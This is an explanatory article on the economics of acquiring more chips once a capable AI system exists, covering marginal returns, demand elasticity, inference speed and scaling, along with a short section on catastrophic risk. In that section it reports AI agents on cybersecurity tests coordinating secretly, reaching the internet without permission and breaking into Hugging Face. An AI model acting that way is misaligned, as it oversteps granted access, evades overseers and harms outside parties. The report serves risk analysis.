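# Incentives to acquire more computing hardware once a capable AI system exists

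## Background: running a finished AI system on more hardware

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer sets through a long and expensive computation. The finished weights are stored in a file. Copying the file to another machine costs almost nothing, and the copy has every ability of the original. But each running copy needs chips and electricity, so a company with a fixed number of chips can get only a limited amount of work from its model per day, however many times it copies the file. To get more work, it must find more hardware or make the software use less of it. People who study AI risk have long asked how much hardware a developer would want at that point and how quickly it could get it. The question is now also a practical one, because AI systems earn large sums.

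An employer who wants a second engineer must find another person who spent years learning the trade, whereas a trained AI system can be run on more hardware without being trained again. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built this difference into its economic model *GATE* (2025). In GATE, producing the weights is a fixed cost, and running the AI system is a cost that recurs with every use. The weights are non-rival, meaning that any number of users can use them at once without wearing them out.

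*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) illustrates that recurring cost at small scale, using agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. The researchers ran a fairly small model on their own machines, where four H200 chips (a high-end type from Nvidia) could run about ten agents. One team of 100 agents used 40 of these chips for 12 hours, and on one task it needed another 100 chips, of the older H100 type, to grade the results. Adding agents required no new software, but because of the hardware needed, the researchers tested single teams of 16 to 100 agents on only four tasks, with one to five runs for each team size.

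Commercial developers face the same limit at a much larger scale, and they often measure it in electrical power. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) cites an agreement under which the chipmaker Cerebras supplies OpenAI with 750 megawatts of capacity for running models, about three quarters of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From chips to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* roughly estimated how much work OpenAI's chips could do. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. (An H100 cost around $30,000 in early 2025 and can perform about 10^15 operations a second.) Allowing for the idle capacity that real workloads leave, these chips could perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, the fragment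 of a word that language models read and write. These figures, together with data on how many messages ChatGPT sends, gave a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of people whose work OpenAI's chips could do depends on how many tokens equal a day of human work, which is hard to estimate. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens, and the chips could do the work of 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

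That interval is very wide, and the figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not represent 7 million jobs. Despite this uncertainty, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of workers if the model and the kind of task stay the same.

As software improves, the same hardware can run more copies of a system. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, but much of it comes from programs that need fewer operations for the same result. A developer satisfied with last year's performance could run many more copies this year on the same budget.

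### Terms

*Compute* is the usual word for computing hardware and the calculation it performs. People count it in chips, in chip-hours or in operations.

*Training* is the computation that produces a model. A hypothetical training run that costs $200 million costs the same whether the developer later runs ten copies of the model or ten million.

*Inference* is the computation that runs a finished model, and its cost grows in proportion to use. Epoch AI estimated that a debugging job that would take a software engineer an hour, at a wage of $50 to $100, cost $1 to $10 in GPT-5 tokens.

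*Experimental compute* is the computing power used for trial runs that test ideas for better models. For instance, before a long training run, researchers might train two small models with different recipes and keep the one that works better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of released models.

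A *copy* is one running instance of a model, able to work alongside other instances. The ten agents on four chips were ten copies. A duplicate file stored on a disk doesn't count as a copy because it isn't running.

Training and inference are not fully separate. Developers continue to train models after release, and a model that uses more inference computation on a hard problem can sometimes match one that had more training. Still, a training run is a one-time cost, while inference adds a cost with each use.

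*Marginal return* is the extra value from one more unit of hardware. Suppose 100 chips earn a company $1,000 a day, and a 101st raises the total to $1,008. The average chip earns about $10 a day, but the marginal return is $8. A company deciding whether to add a chip should use the marginal return.

*Elasticity* puts the same fact in percentages. It is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input, while all other inputs stay as they are. For an output Y and an input X,

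elasticity = (dY/dX) × (X/Y).

In the example, the elasticity is 8 × 100/1,000, or 0.8, so 1% more chips brings 0.8% more earnings. If the elasticity stays at 0.8 as the company grows, doubling its chips multiplies its earnings by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. At an elasticity of 1, doubling its chips would double its earnings.

### Building, running and improving

Talk of "scaling AI" tends to run together three decisions that differ in what the developer buys and in how much it knows beforehand.

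Developers of a first capable system must pay for experiments and training before anyone can be sure that the result will be worth having. A system counts as "capable" here if it does work worth more than a trivial sum, whether or not it matches people at everything.

Running more copies of a system that already works carries relatively little risk. The developer can see what customers pay for the system's output, use the added hardware for inference, and expand in small steps. A company whose coding assistant has a waiting list might rent another thousand chips this month and see whether the list shrinks.

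The developer can also use the system to build a better one. Copies of the model work as researchers, writing code, proposing changes and running trials. This requires compute for running the copies and the trials, and usually for another training run at the end. The outcome is uncertain, as it was for the first system, but the developer now has a workforce that it lacked the first time.

Once a capable AI system exists, its developer must still decide how widely to run it and how much hardware to devote to improving it. The same chips can often do either job, so an outsider who reads that a company has ordered 100,000 chips cannot tell how it will use them. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 about 44% of OpenAI's 1.1 million H100 equivalents ran models, while the rest went to training and experiments.

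Running more copies of an AI system and improving it also proceed at different speeds. More copies need more chips or more efficient software, and chips take time to make. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Software can improve without waiting for new chips. In *GATE*, a software improvement raises the output of every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, add that a developer can put an improved model straight back to work on research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* calls the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating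 through better software alone while the hardware stays the same.

### History of the question

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen to population and wages if people could copy human minds into computers. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, asked how much spare hardware the world would have when the first human-level AI arrived. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its cognitive work, including in more hardware. The fourth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, discusses how long the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would take. Economists then built mathematical models of these questions. *GATE* (2025) models how investment in compute leads to automation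 and how the resulting growth pays for more investment. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked under what conditions AI progress would speed up without any growth in human labour or other outside inputs.

### Why the number of copies matters for catastrophic risk

Ten million copies of a capable AI system present different dangers from a single copy, and governments, rivals and the developer itself have only the time between the two to react. That time could be very short if the chips for ten million copies already exist and the developer can access them. If someone has to build the chips and power stations first, it could take years, and the construction would be hard to hide.

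Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the possible jump. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the average of about 500,000 that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills. The result is 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a range of 2 to 200 million to allow for error. Leading companies, by comparison, employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computation than current ones. This may well be false at first, since a developer might reach that level only by letting each copy compute for much longer.

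The number of copies running matters partly because copies can act together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly working alone. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so a flaw that would be a nuisance in one copy can appear in all of them at once.

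Some defences do not speed up along with the software. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. Sandberg warned in his 2010 blog post *Why early singularities are softer* that a sudden transition would find most societies unprepared and tempt developers to compromise on safety.

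A fast transition would not necessarily end badly. AI could also speed up safety research, and Yudkowsky, who took the fast scenario seriously, thought the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. But a fast transition would leave less time to correct any fault discovered in a widely copied system.

### What companies already show

AI systems now do paid work at scale, so part of this can be observed rather than theorized. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of it came from customers who pay by the token, so the revenue roughly tracks the amount of inference they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports from the company's filing that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least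 $1 million over the preceding twelve months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Improvement is harder to observe from outside. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures give little indication of how much hardware the work used. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much AI companies spend on inference for their own research and found none.

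## The purchase decision: cost, gain and where buying stops

A developer with a working system should keep buying chips until the next one would bring in only as much as it costs. In the earlier example, the 101st chip added $8 a day. If each chip rented for $9 a day, a company with 101 chips would have one too many, even though it would make a profit overall.

### What one more chip brings in

For a chip that runs copies of a model for pay, the value per hour is

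value per chip-hour = (value of an hour's work × share of hours used) ÷ chips per copy.

Suppose a copy does work worth $100 an hour, has paying work 60% of the time and needs four chips. Each chip then brings in $15 an hour. If better software lets the copy run on two chips, the figure doubles to $30.

Carl Shulman made a simple version of this calculation in a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He thinks an H100, which costs around $30,000, has computing power close to a human brain's. If it could do the work of someone paid $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. That assumes each copy of the AI needs one chip and is never idle. If each copy needed four chips and had paid work half the time, payback would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days, which is still very quick for industrial equipment.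 Shulman concluded that buyers could pay chip prices far above today's.

### What one more chip costs

A developer that rents chips can compare the value per hour directly with the rent. A developer that buys them still owns something at the end of the year, so the purchase price overstates the yearly cost. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived how much a computer must earn to be worth owning:

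required earnings per year = (interest rate − growth rate of computer prices) × price.

When prices fall, their growth rate is negative and the required earnings go up. In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, a decline of about 35% a year. At 10% interest, a $30,000 chip would then have to earn at a rate of about $13,400 a year, against $3,000 if chip prices stayed constant. Falling prices are therefore a reason to wait, but a weak one when the gain is large. The chip that brings in $15 an hour earns more than $130,000 a year. Hanson's formula leaves out electricity and wear, which raise the required earnings somewhat.

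A very large buyer has a further cost, because its own orders push up the price. If it buys Q chips at price P, it spends P × Q, and one more chip adds

marginal cost = P × (1 + 1/supply elasticity).

The supply elasticity is the percentage increase in chips offered when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a buyer of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each faces a supply elasticity of 2. Ordering another 1,000 chips, or 1% more, raises the price by 0.5%, to $30,150. The buyer pays that price for the new chips and an extra $150 for each of the other 100,000, so the 1,000 chips add about $45 million to the bill, or $45,000 each. A buyer that has fixed the price of its earlier orders by contract avoids most of this extra cost.

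### A worked example: one engineer per chip

Suppose an AI system could do everything a human software engineer does, and one copy ran on a single H100-equivalent chip. At mid-2026 market rates for engineers, the chip would earn over $250,000 a year. That is about 15 times the cost of renting it at short notice on the spot market.

With a gap that wide, a developer would want many more chips. But customers pay for the most valuable work first, so each further batch of engineering work is worth less than the last. How fast the value falls depends on the demand elasticity, e: the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price drops by 1%. If e stays constant and the quantity of work grows to n times its starting level, the value of an hour's work falls in proportion to n^(−1/e). Buying stops when the value has come down to the chip's rent:

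15 × n^(−1/e) = 1, so n = 15^e.

This gives about 4 times the starting quantity for e = 0.5, 15 times for e = 1, and 225 times for e = 2. How much expansion a fifteenfold gap between value and cost can justify therefore depends heavily on e.

The calculation assumes many competing sellers, each too small to affect the price of the work. A sole seller would stop earlier. When it adds a copy, it lowers the price of the work that all its other copies do, so the extra copy brings in only (1 − 1/e) times the going price. The sole seller stops at

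n = (15 × (1 − 1/e))^e.

| Demand elasticity | Competing sellers stop at | Total earnings at that point | Sole seller stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 times the start | 0.26 times the start | no expansion |
| 1 | 15 times | unchanged | no expansion |
| 1.5 | 58 times | 3.9 times | 11 times |
| 2 | 225 times | 15 times | 56 times |

If the price elasticity of demand is 1, customers spend the same total however much work is sold, so a sole seller that adds chips only adds to its costs. If it is below 1, customers spend less in total as the work becomes more plentiful, and the seller would do better to cut back. Both results apply only once the seller's AI copies do all the work of that kind. While human engineers still do some of it, even a sole seller can expand by charging slightly less than they do.

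A market with a few large developers falls in between. With three equal sellers, each bears only a third of the loss that its new copies cause by lowering the price. When e = 1, a sole seller would not expand at all, but three sellers who each take the others' quantities as given would stop at 10 times the starting quantity.

The example also assumes that chip rents stay fixed. If the total supply of chips to developers has an elasticity of 2, rents rise with the square root of the quantity. At a demand elasticity of 2, competing sellers then stop expanding at 15 times the starting quantity instead of 225 times, and chip rents are nearly four times as high. A slow supply of chips can therefore limit the number of copies as much as weak demand can.

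### Copies that accept low wages

In 1994 Hanson considered the same stopping point from the copies' point of view. These copies are "uploads", computer models of particular human brains, so each has its own wishes and can refuse work. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

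As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage an upload will accept, uploads who are willing to copy themselves gain by making another copy. A few such uploads are enough to push the wage down to near the lowest that any of them accepts. Many of the earlier contract lawyers lose their jobs, although the total number rises, and a large share of those working are copies of a single person. Hanson expected lenders to speed this up by looking for capable uploads who would work for very little.

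An AI system that is paid no wages can work for less, down to the cost of its hardware. In Hanson's later model, investors add machine workers until a worker's wage equals the yearly cost of a computer that could replace that worker. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson's 1994 essay also describes conditions under which the wage would stay high. Training an upload for a profession is expensive, so its family of copies might recover that expense by charging well above the cost of making one more copy. Some families might decide centrally how many copies to make in order to control prices. In a footnote, Hanson limits the argument to cases with enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep their wages high.

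The owner of an AI model is like such a family from the start, because it decides how many copies run unless it publishes the weights or someone steals them. The number of developers with comparable systems therefore strongly affects whether copies multiply until their work is worth no more than the hardware. In the worked example with e = 2, a single owner would stop at 56 times the starting quantity, and each new competitor would move the total closer to 225 times.

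### When AI can do all essential work

In the example, one kind of work becomes plentiful while the rest of the economy stays the same. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studied the opposite case, in which AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing.

Restrepo divides work into two types. "Bottleneck" work must expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, moving goods and advancing science. "Supplementary" work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth. In the model, compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Output then becomes

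output = A × (compute + compute saved by human workers) + a limited contribution from supplementary human work.

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. The terms for human work stay bounded while compute grows, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute.

Returns stay above zero here because the economy can spread new compute over all essential tasks at once. A million extra engineers are worth little if nobody builds the power stations they design, but in this economy some of the compute goes to building them. While compute is the scarce factor, its marginal value falls during the transition and then levels off at a positive constant. If that constant exceeds the cost of making and powering another chip, buyers always have a worthwhile use for one more. In the terms of the worked example, demand has become infinitely elastic.

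Restrepo's result depends on the strong assumptions that computers can control machines well enough to do physical work and that no other input, such as land, runs short. The model also takes the growth of compute as given, so it does not explain who buys the hardware or why. But people in the model earn at most the value of the compute that would replace them, so a fifteenfold gap between pay and chip rent, as in the engineer-on-a-chip example, could not last.

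Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, examined what happens if physical capital grows more slowly than the number of AI workers. Barnett used a standard formula for output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and A here stands for the level of technology. One more worker adds a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Since a is below 1, that amount shrinks as AI workers multiply and capital stays fixed. Barnett thinks this could well happen for a time, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task.

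With capital fixed, the formula implies a demand elasticity for labour of 1/(1 − a). If a is 0.5, the elasticity is 2, which gives the 225-fold expansion. The elasticity is above 1 for any a between 0 and 1, so using this formula assumes that demand for labour is elastic. New technology would raise the number of workers at which buying stops. At an elasticity of 2, doubling A quadruples that number. Barnett expects that innovation could offset the shortage of capital for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits.

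### Is demand for skilled work elastic?

Whether hardware expands fourfold or several hundredfold depends on the elasticity of demand for compute, and the evidence on that is mixed. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that, historically, each doubling of the amount of compute raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. If demand had not otherwise changed, that would imply an elasticity of 1.25. At that elasticity, competing developers in the worked example would stop at about 30 times the starting quantity, and a sole seller at about 4 times. But people kept finding new uses for computers, and some of the added revenue came from those uses, so the true elasticity was probably lower.

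Shulman doesn't expect the historical figure to last. Computers increased the amount of arithmetic billions of times over, while the other inputs to production didn't keep up. When a country's population doubles, by contrast, every kind of human work can expand, and output roughly doubles once capital has adjusted. As AI becomes able to replace people in more tasks, Shulman expects doubling compute to at least double revenue. This is close to Restrepo's result and depends on the same condition, that AI can do nearly all the tasks.

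Data on today's AI customers come largely from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through it, found that demand was inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheap models. The study also found some evidence that people used very cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that total token use rose. Comparing models with different prices can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, because the expensive models are often better.

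A sale on OpenRouter's marketplace in July and August 2026 gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by up to 60% and its Luna model by up to 90%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but about 10% for a third OpenAI model that stayed at full price. At the full discounts, customers would have spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna as before, so demand for both models was elastic.

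However, roughly three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies. A developer can face elastic demand for its own model even if overall demand for AI work is much less elastic. It then has a reason to buy chips and cut prices, although part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. The sale also lasted under three weeks, which was too short for most firms to reorganise their work around cheaper AI.

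Such reorganisation could make demand more elastic over time. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that when tokens become cheaper, firms adopt more complex agents that use more tokens per task. Total spending on compute can then rise as its price falls, provided the elasticity of demand is above 1. This is a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount used.

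The same condition determines how better software changes a developer's demand for hardware. If each copy needs half as many chips, the number of copies worth running is multiplied by 2^e and the number of chips by 2^(e−1), where e is the elasticity. The developer then wants twice as many chips if the elasticity is 2, but 29% fewer if it is 0.5.

### Steps that more copies cannot hasten

Customers pay for finished products, which usually need some steps that AI copies don't perform. A drug trial that has to follow patients for a year takes a year whether a thousand or a million copies designed the drug. Hanson noted in 1994 that even very capable uploads would need time to settle into work, because each job is somewhat different and people learn most of it from co-workers.

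Software has few physical steps, so it should be among the easiest cases for AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched their activity with records of their AI use. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller at later stages, with MIT Sloan reporting 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

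They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so at 0.25 AI effort is a poor replacement for the human part of the job.

The effect on chip purchases could be large. Suppose AI and human effort initially contribute equally to the value of a piece of software, and human effort stays fixed. In the standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, even unlimited AI effort raises output by no more than 26%. If the value of AI effort began at 15 times its cost and the software's price stayed the same, buying would stop when AI effort reached about 2.4 times its starting level.

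That estimate describes the tools and working habits of one period. The limit loosens when AI takes over the human steps as well, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. Economists disagree about how much of the work AI must take over before the gains become large. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the steps that hold back everything else.

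Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, support this with a study of American growth. Within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines, and the tasks still done by people slow overall growth.

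Human-only jobs limit growth less in Hanson's model. If machines can do every job, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If human-only jobs keep a fifth of labour's former share of output, the doubling time lengthens only to 27 months. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about substitution. In Hanson's formula, plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work, whereas weak links rule that out. The estimate from software development supports weak links, at least while people still review and release most of the code.

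Bottlenecks that limit the commercial value of extra copies limit their danger less. Jones points out that damage to a single weak link can be very costly. Someone could misuse a system that is superhuman only at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if slow human steps elsewhere kept the system from adding much to economic output.

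## What additional hardware buys

In the engineer-on-a-chip example, the developer uses every new chip to run one more copy of the same model. The developer could instead use them to run existing copies faster, let each copy work longer on a problem, or train a better model. The returns to these four uses differ widely.

### More copies

Doubling the chips roughly doubles the output if copies of the AI system can work separately, as when a company has 10,000 contracts to translate and no translation depends on another. For such work, the elasticity of output with respect to hardware is close to 1.

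Total output then depends on the stock of chips and on how much text each copy has to handle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips (two recent Nvidia types) in the world at the end of 2025 could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second if they ran a model similar to Kimi K2.6. The figure depends on request length, because a copy that must keep referring to a long document takes up much more of a chip's capacity.

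New copies can also skip the time it takes to learn a job. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) notes that a developer can copy an AI system's memory along with its program. If one copy spends a week learning a firm's accounts, the firm can run a thousand copies that already know them.

Returns fall when many copies work on the same problem, because they duplicate each other's efforts. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

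1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each copy of an AI system has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with 10 copies, 88% with 20 and 98.5% with 40. The first doubling adds 23 percentage points and the second about 10. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A developer can reduce this duplication by giving each copy a different approach to try.

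Copies of an AI system that divide up a problem have to coordinate. Suppose each copy spends 0.1% of its time keeping up with each of the others. A team of 100 then loses about a tenth of its time. Total output peaks at about 500 copies, which together do the work of 250. A team of 1,000 gets almost nothing done.

Putting one copy in charge avoids most of this, because the others then need to communicate only with the leader. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model coordinated hundreds of subagents in testing, and sometimes more than a thousand. But the leader still has to read what they produce, so a thousand subagents may not accomplish ten times as much as a hundred.

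### Faster copies

Extra copies of an AI system help little when each step of a task depends on the one before, as in a long proof or a search for the cause of a software bug. A faster copy would shorten such work, but hardware that speeds up a single copy is harder to buy than hardware to run more copies.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. When the chip serves a single user, reading them takes far longer than the arithmetic. One reading can be used for many users, so operators group requests into batches. In the simplest model in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 can serve about 300 users together before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, each added user raises the chip's total output without slowing anyone down.

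The operator can increase the speed for each user by spreading the weights over several chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes a minimum time even if it carries almost no data. In a simplified form of Erdil's model,

time per token = 2d × (√N − 1) + R/N,

where N is the number of chips and R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The delay d is the number of layers, times the exchanges per layer, times the time a signal takes to pass between neighbouring chips. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, R is about 42 milliseconds and d is 0.32 milliseconds. With batches of about 300 users, the formula gives these results:

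| Chips | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 | 7,100 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 | 5,900 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | 2,700 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | 490 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips. Beyond that, exchanging results adds more delay than faster reading saves, so 100 chips are slower than 26 regardless of what the customer pays. Total output per chip falls with each increase in the number of chips in the table. Without the delays, eight times as many chips would give four times the speed for only twice the cost per token, and the operator could repeat this indefinitely.

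Erdil's fuller model also includes the time it takes to send data between chips, which grows with batch size, so fast service requires smaller batches as well as more chips. In one economical arrangement for Llama 3 70B, with compressed weights and a small helper model predicting upcoming tokens, seven chips serve 136 users at 107 tokens a second each, at a cost of $0.27 per million tokens.

The highest possible speed is 189 tokens a second, with 24 chips serving one user. Erdil assumes each chip costs $2 an hour, so this setup costs about $70 per million tokens, roughly 260 times as much for less than twice the speed. An operator could lower this cost by serving a few users at once, with little loss of speed.

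Better hardware raises these speeds only slowly. Erdil found that each new generation of Nvidia chips increased the speed available at a given cost by about 25%. Larger models are also slower. Speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. This rule fits the speeds commercial providers achieved with models of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights.

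Customers can already pay extra for speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price ($80 per million output tokens instead of $40). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the same speed-up cost up to six times the standard rate when the company introduced it for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to what speed costs the developer.

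### How much speed helps a whole project

Like the drug trial that has to follow patients for a year, most projects include steps that a faster model can't shorten. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project. If a share s of the original time cannot be accelerated and the rest runs k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

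A ten-week project with two weeks of unavoidable waiting has an s of one fifth. At ten times the speed, the other eight weeks shrink to 0.8, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and is about 3.6 times as fast. At a hundred times the speed, it takes 2.08 weeks and is 4.8 times as fast. The two weeks of waiting remain at any speed, so the project can never go more than five times as fast.

With Anthropic's fast mode, the same project would finish 1.9 times as fast for twice the price per token. This could be worth buying if the deadline matters, but each further increase in speed helps less. At tenfold speed, waiting takes up 71% of the project's time. The developer would then gain more by shortening the wait, for instance by running trials in parallel on spare chips.

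The fixed share can shrink. Amdahl's law assumes that the team carries out the same steps in the same proportions, but researchers with plenty of fast AI labor might plan their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. The fivefold limit would then rise.

### Longer thinking on each problem

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A developer can let the chain grow longer, or have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but performance rises more slowly.

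Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes OpenAI's results for o1, an early reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a school mathematics contest, from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Results like these form a nearly straight line when plotted against cost on a logarithmic scale. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that brute force can produce a similar line, so the line is little evidence that a model uses the extra computation well.

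The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the recent progress in AI came from using more computation per answer. In one of his examples, which uses the hardest questions in a set of competition problems called MATH, training a model to reason raised its score by 6 percentage points when computation per answer stayed the same. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long, at 30 times the cost, added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain.

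Whether those 28 points are worth buying depends on the value of a right answer. If a short attempt costs 10 cents, a long one costs $3, so the developer pays $2.90 more to raise the chance of success by 28 points. This is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about $10. Answers to routine questions are often worth less than that, but finding a security flaw in widely used software could be worth millions.

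**Costs near the limit of ability.** Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compared the cost of AI agents with human wages. The data came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of the AI's attempt by the task's length to get an hourly rate.

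A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour on tasks of any length. The AI models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, but the rate rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute one. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where half of its attempts failed.

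Ord concluded that rising spending was partly responsible for the rapid growth in time horizons, and that practical use would fall further and further behind it. The evidence covered only a few models, and Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were estimates that might be several times too high.

The cost per task can rise because the tasks are larger. If one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does a four-hour task for $20, both cost the same fraction of a human wage. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, but its charts use invented data, so it clarifies the question without settling it. Ord's hourly rates already adjust for task length, and they still rose with time horizon across the models studied.

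Epoch AI's stronger reply is that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months.

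Epoch AI estimated that the cost of having AI do a given job generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that benchmarks may overstate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

A large stock of hardware also lets a developer get results sooner. If costs fall at these rates, five- to tenfold a year, a developer that can spend ten times as much per task gets a result 12 to 17 months before others can afford it. That lead matters little in many uses, but Genewein and colleagues point out that in contests such as cyber-defence, both sides may need the strongest system available and have reason to spend heavily on running it.

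More recent measurements have also been less favourable to Ord's view. METR's expenditure horizon is the level of spending beyond which human workers are better value than AI. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR's paper does not cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

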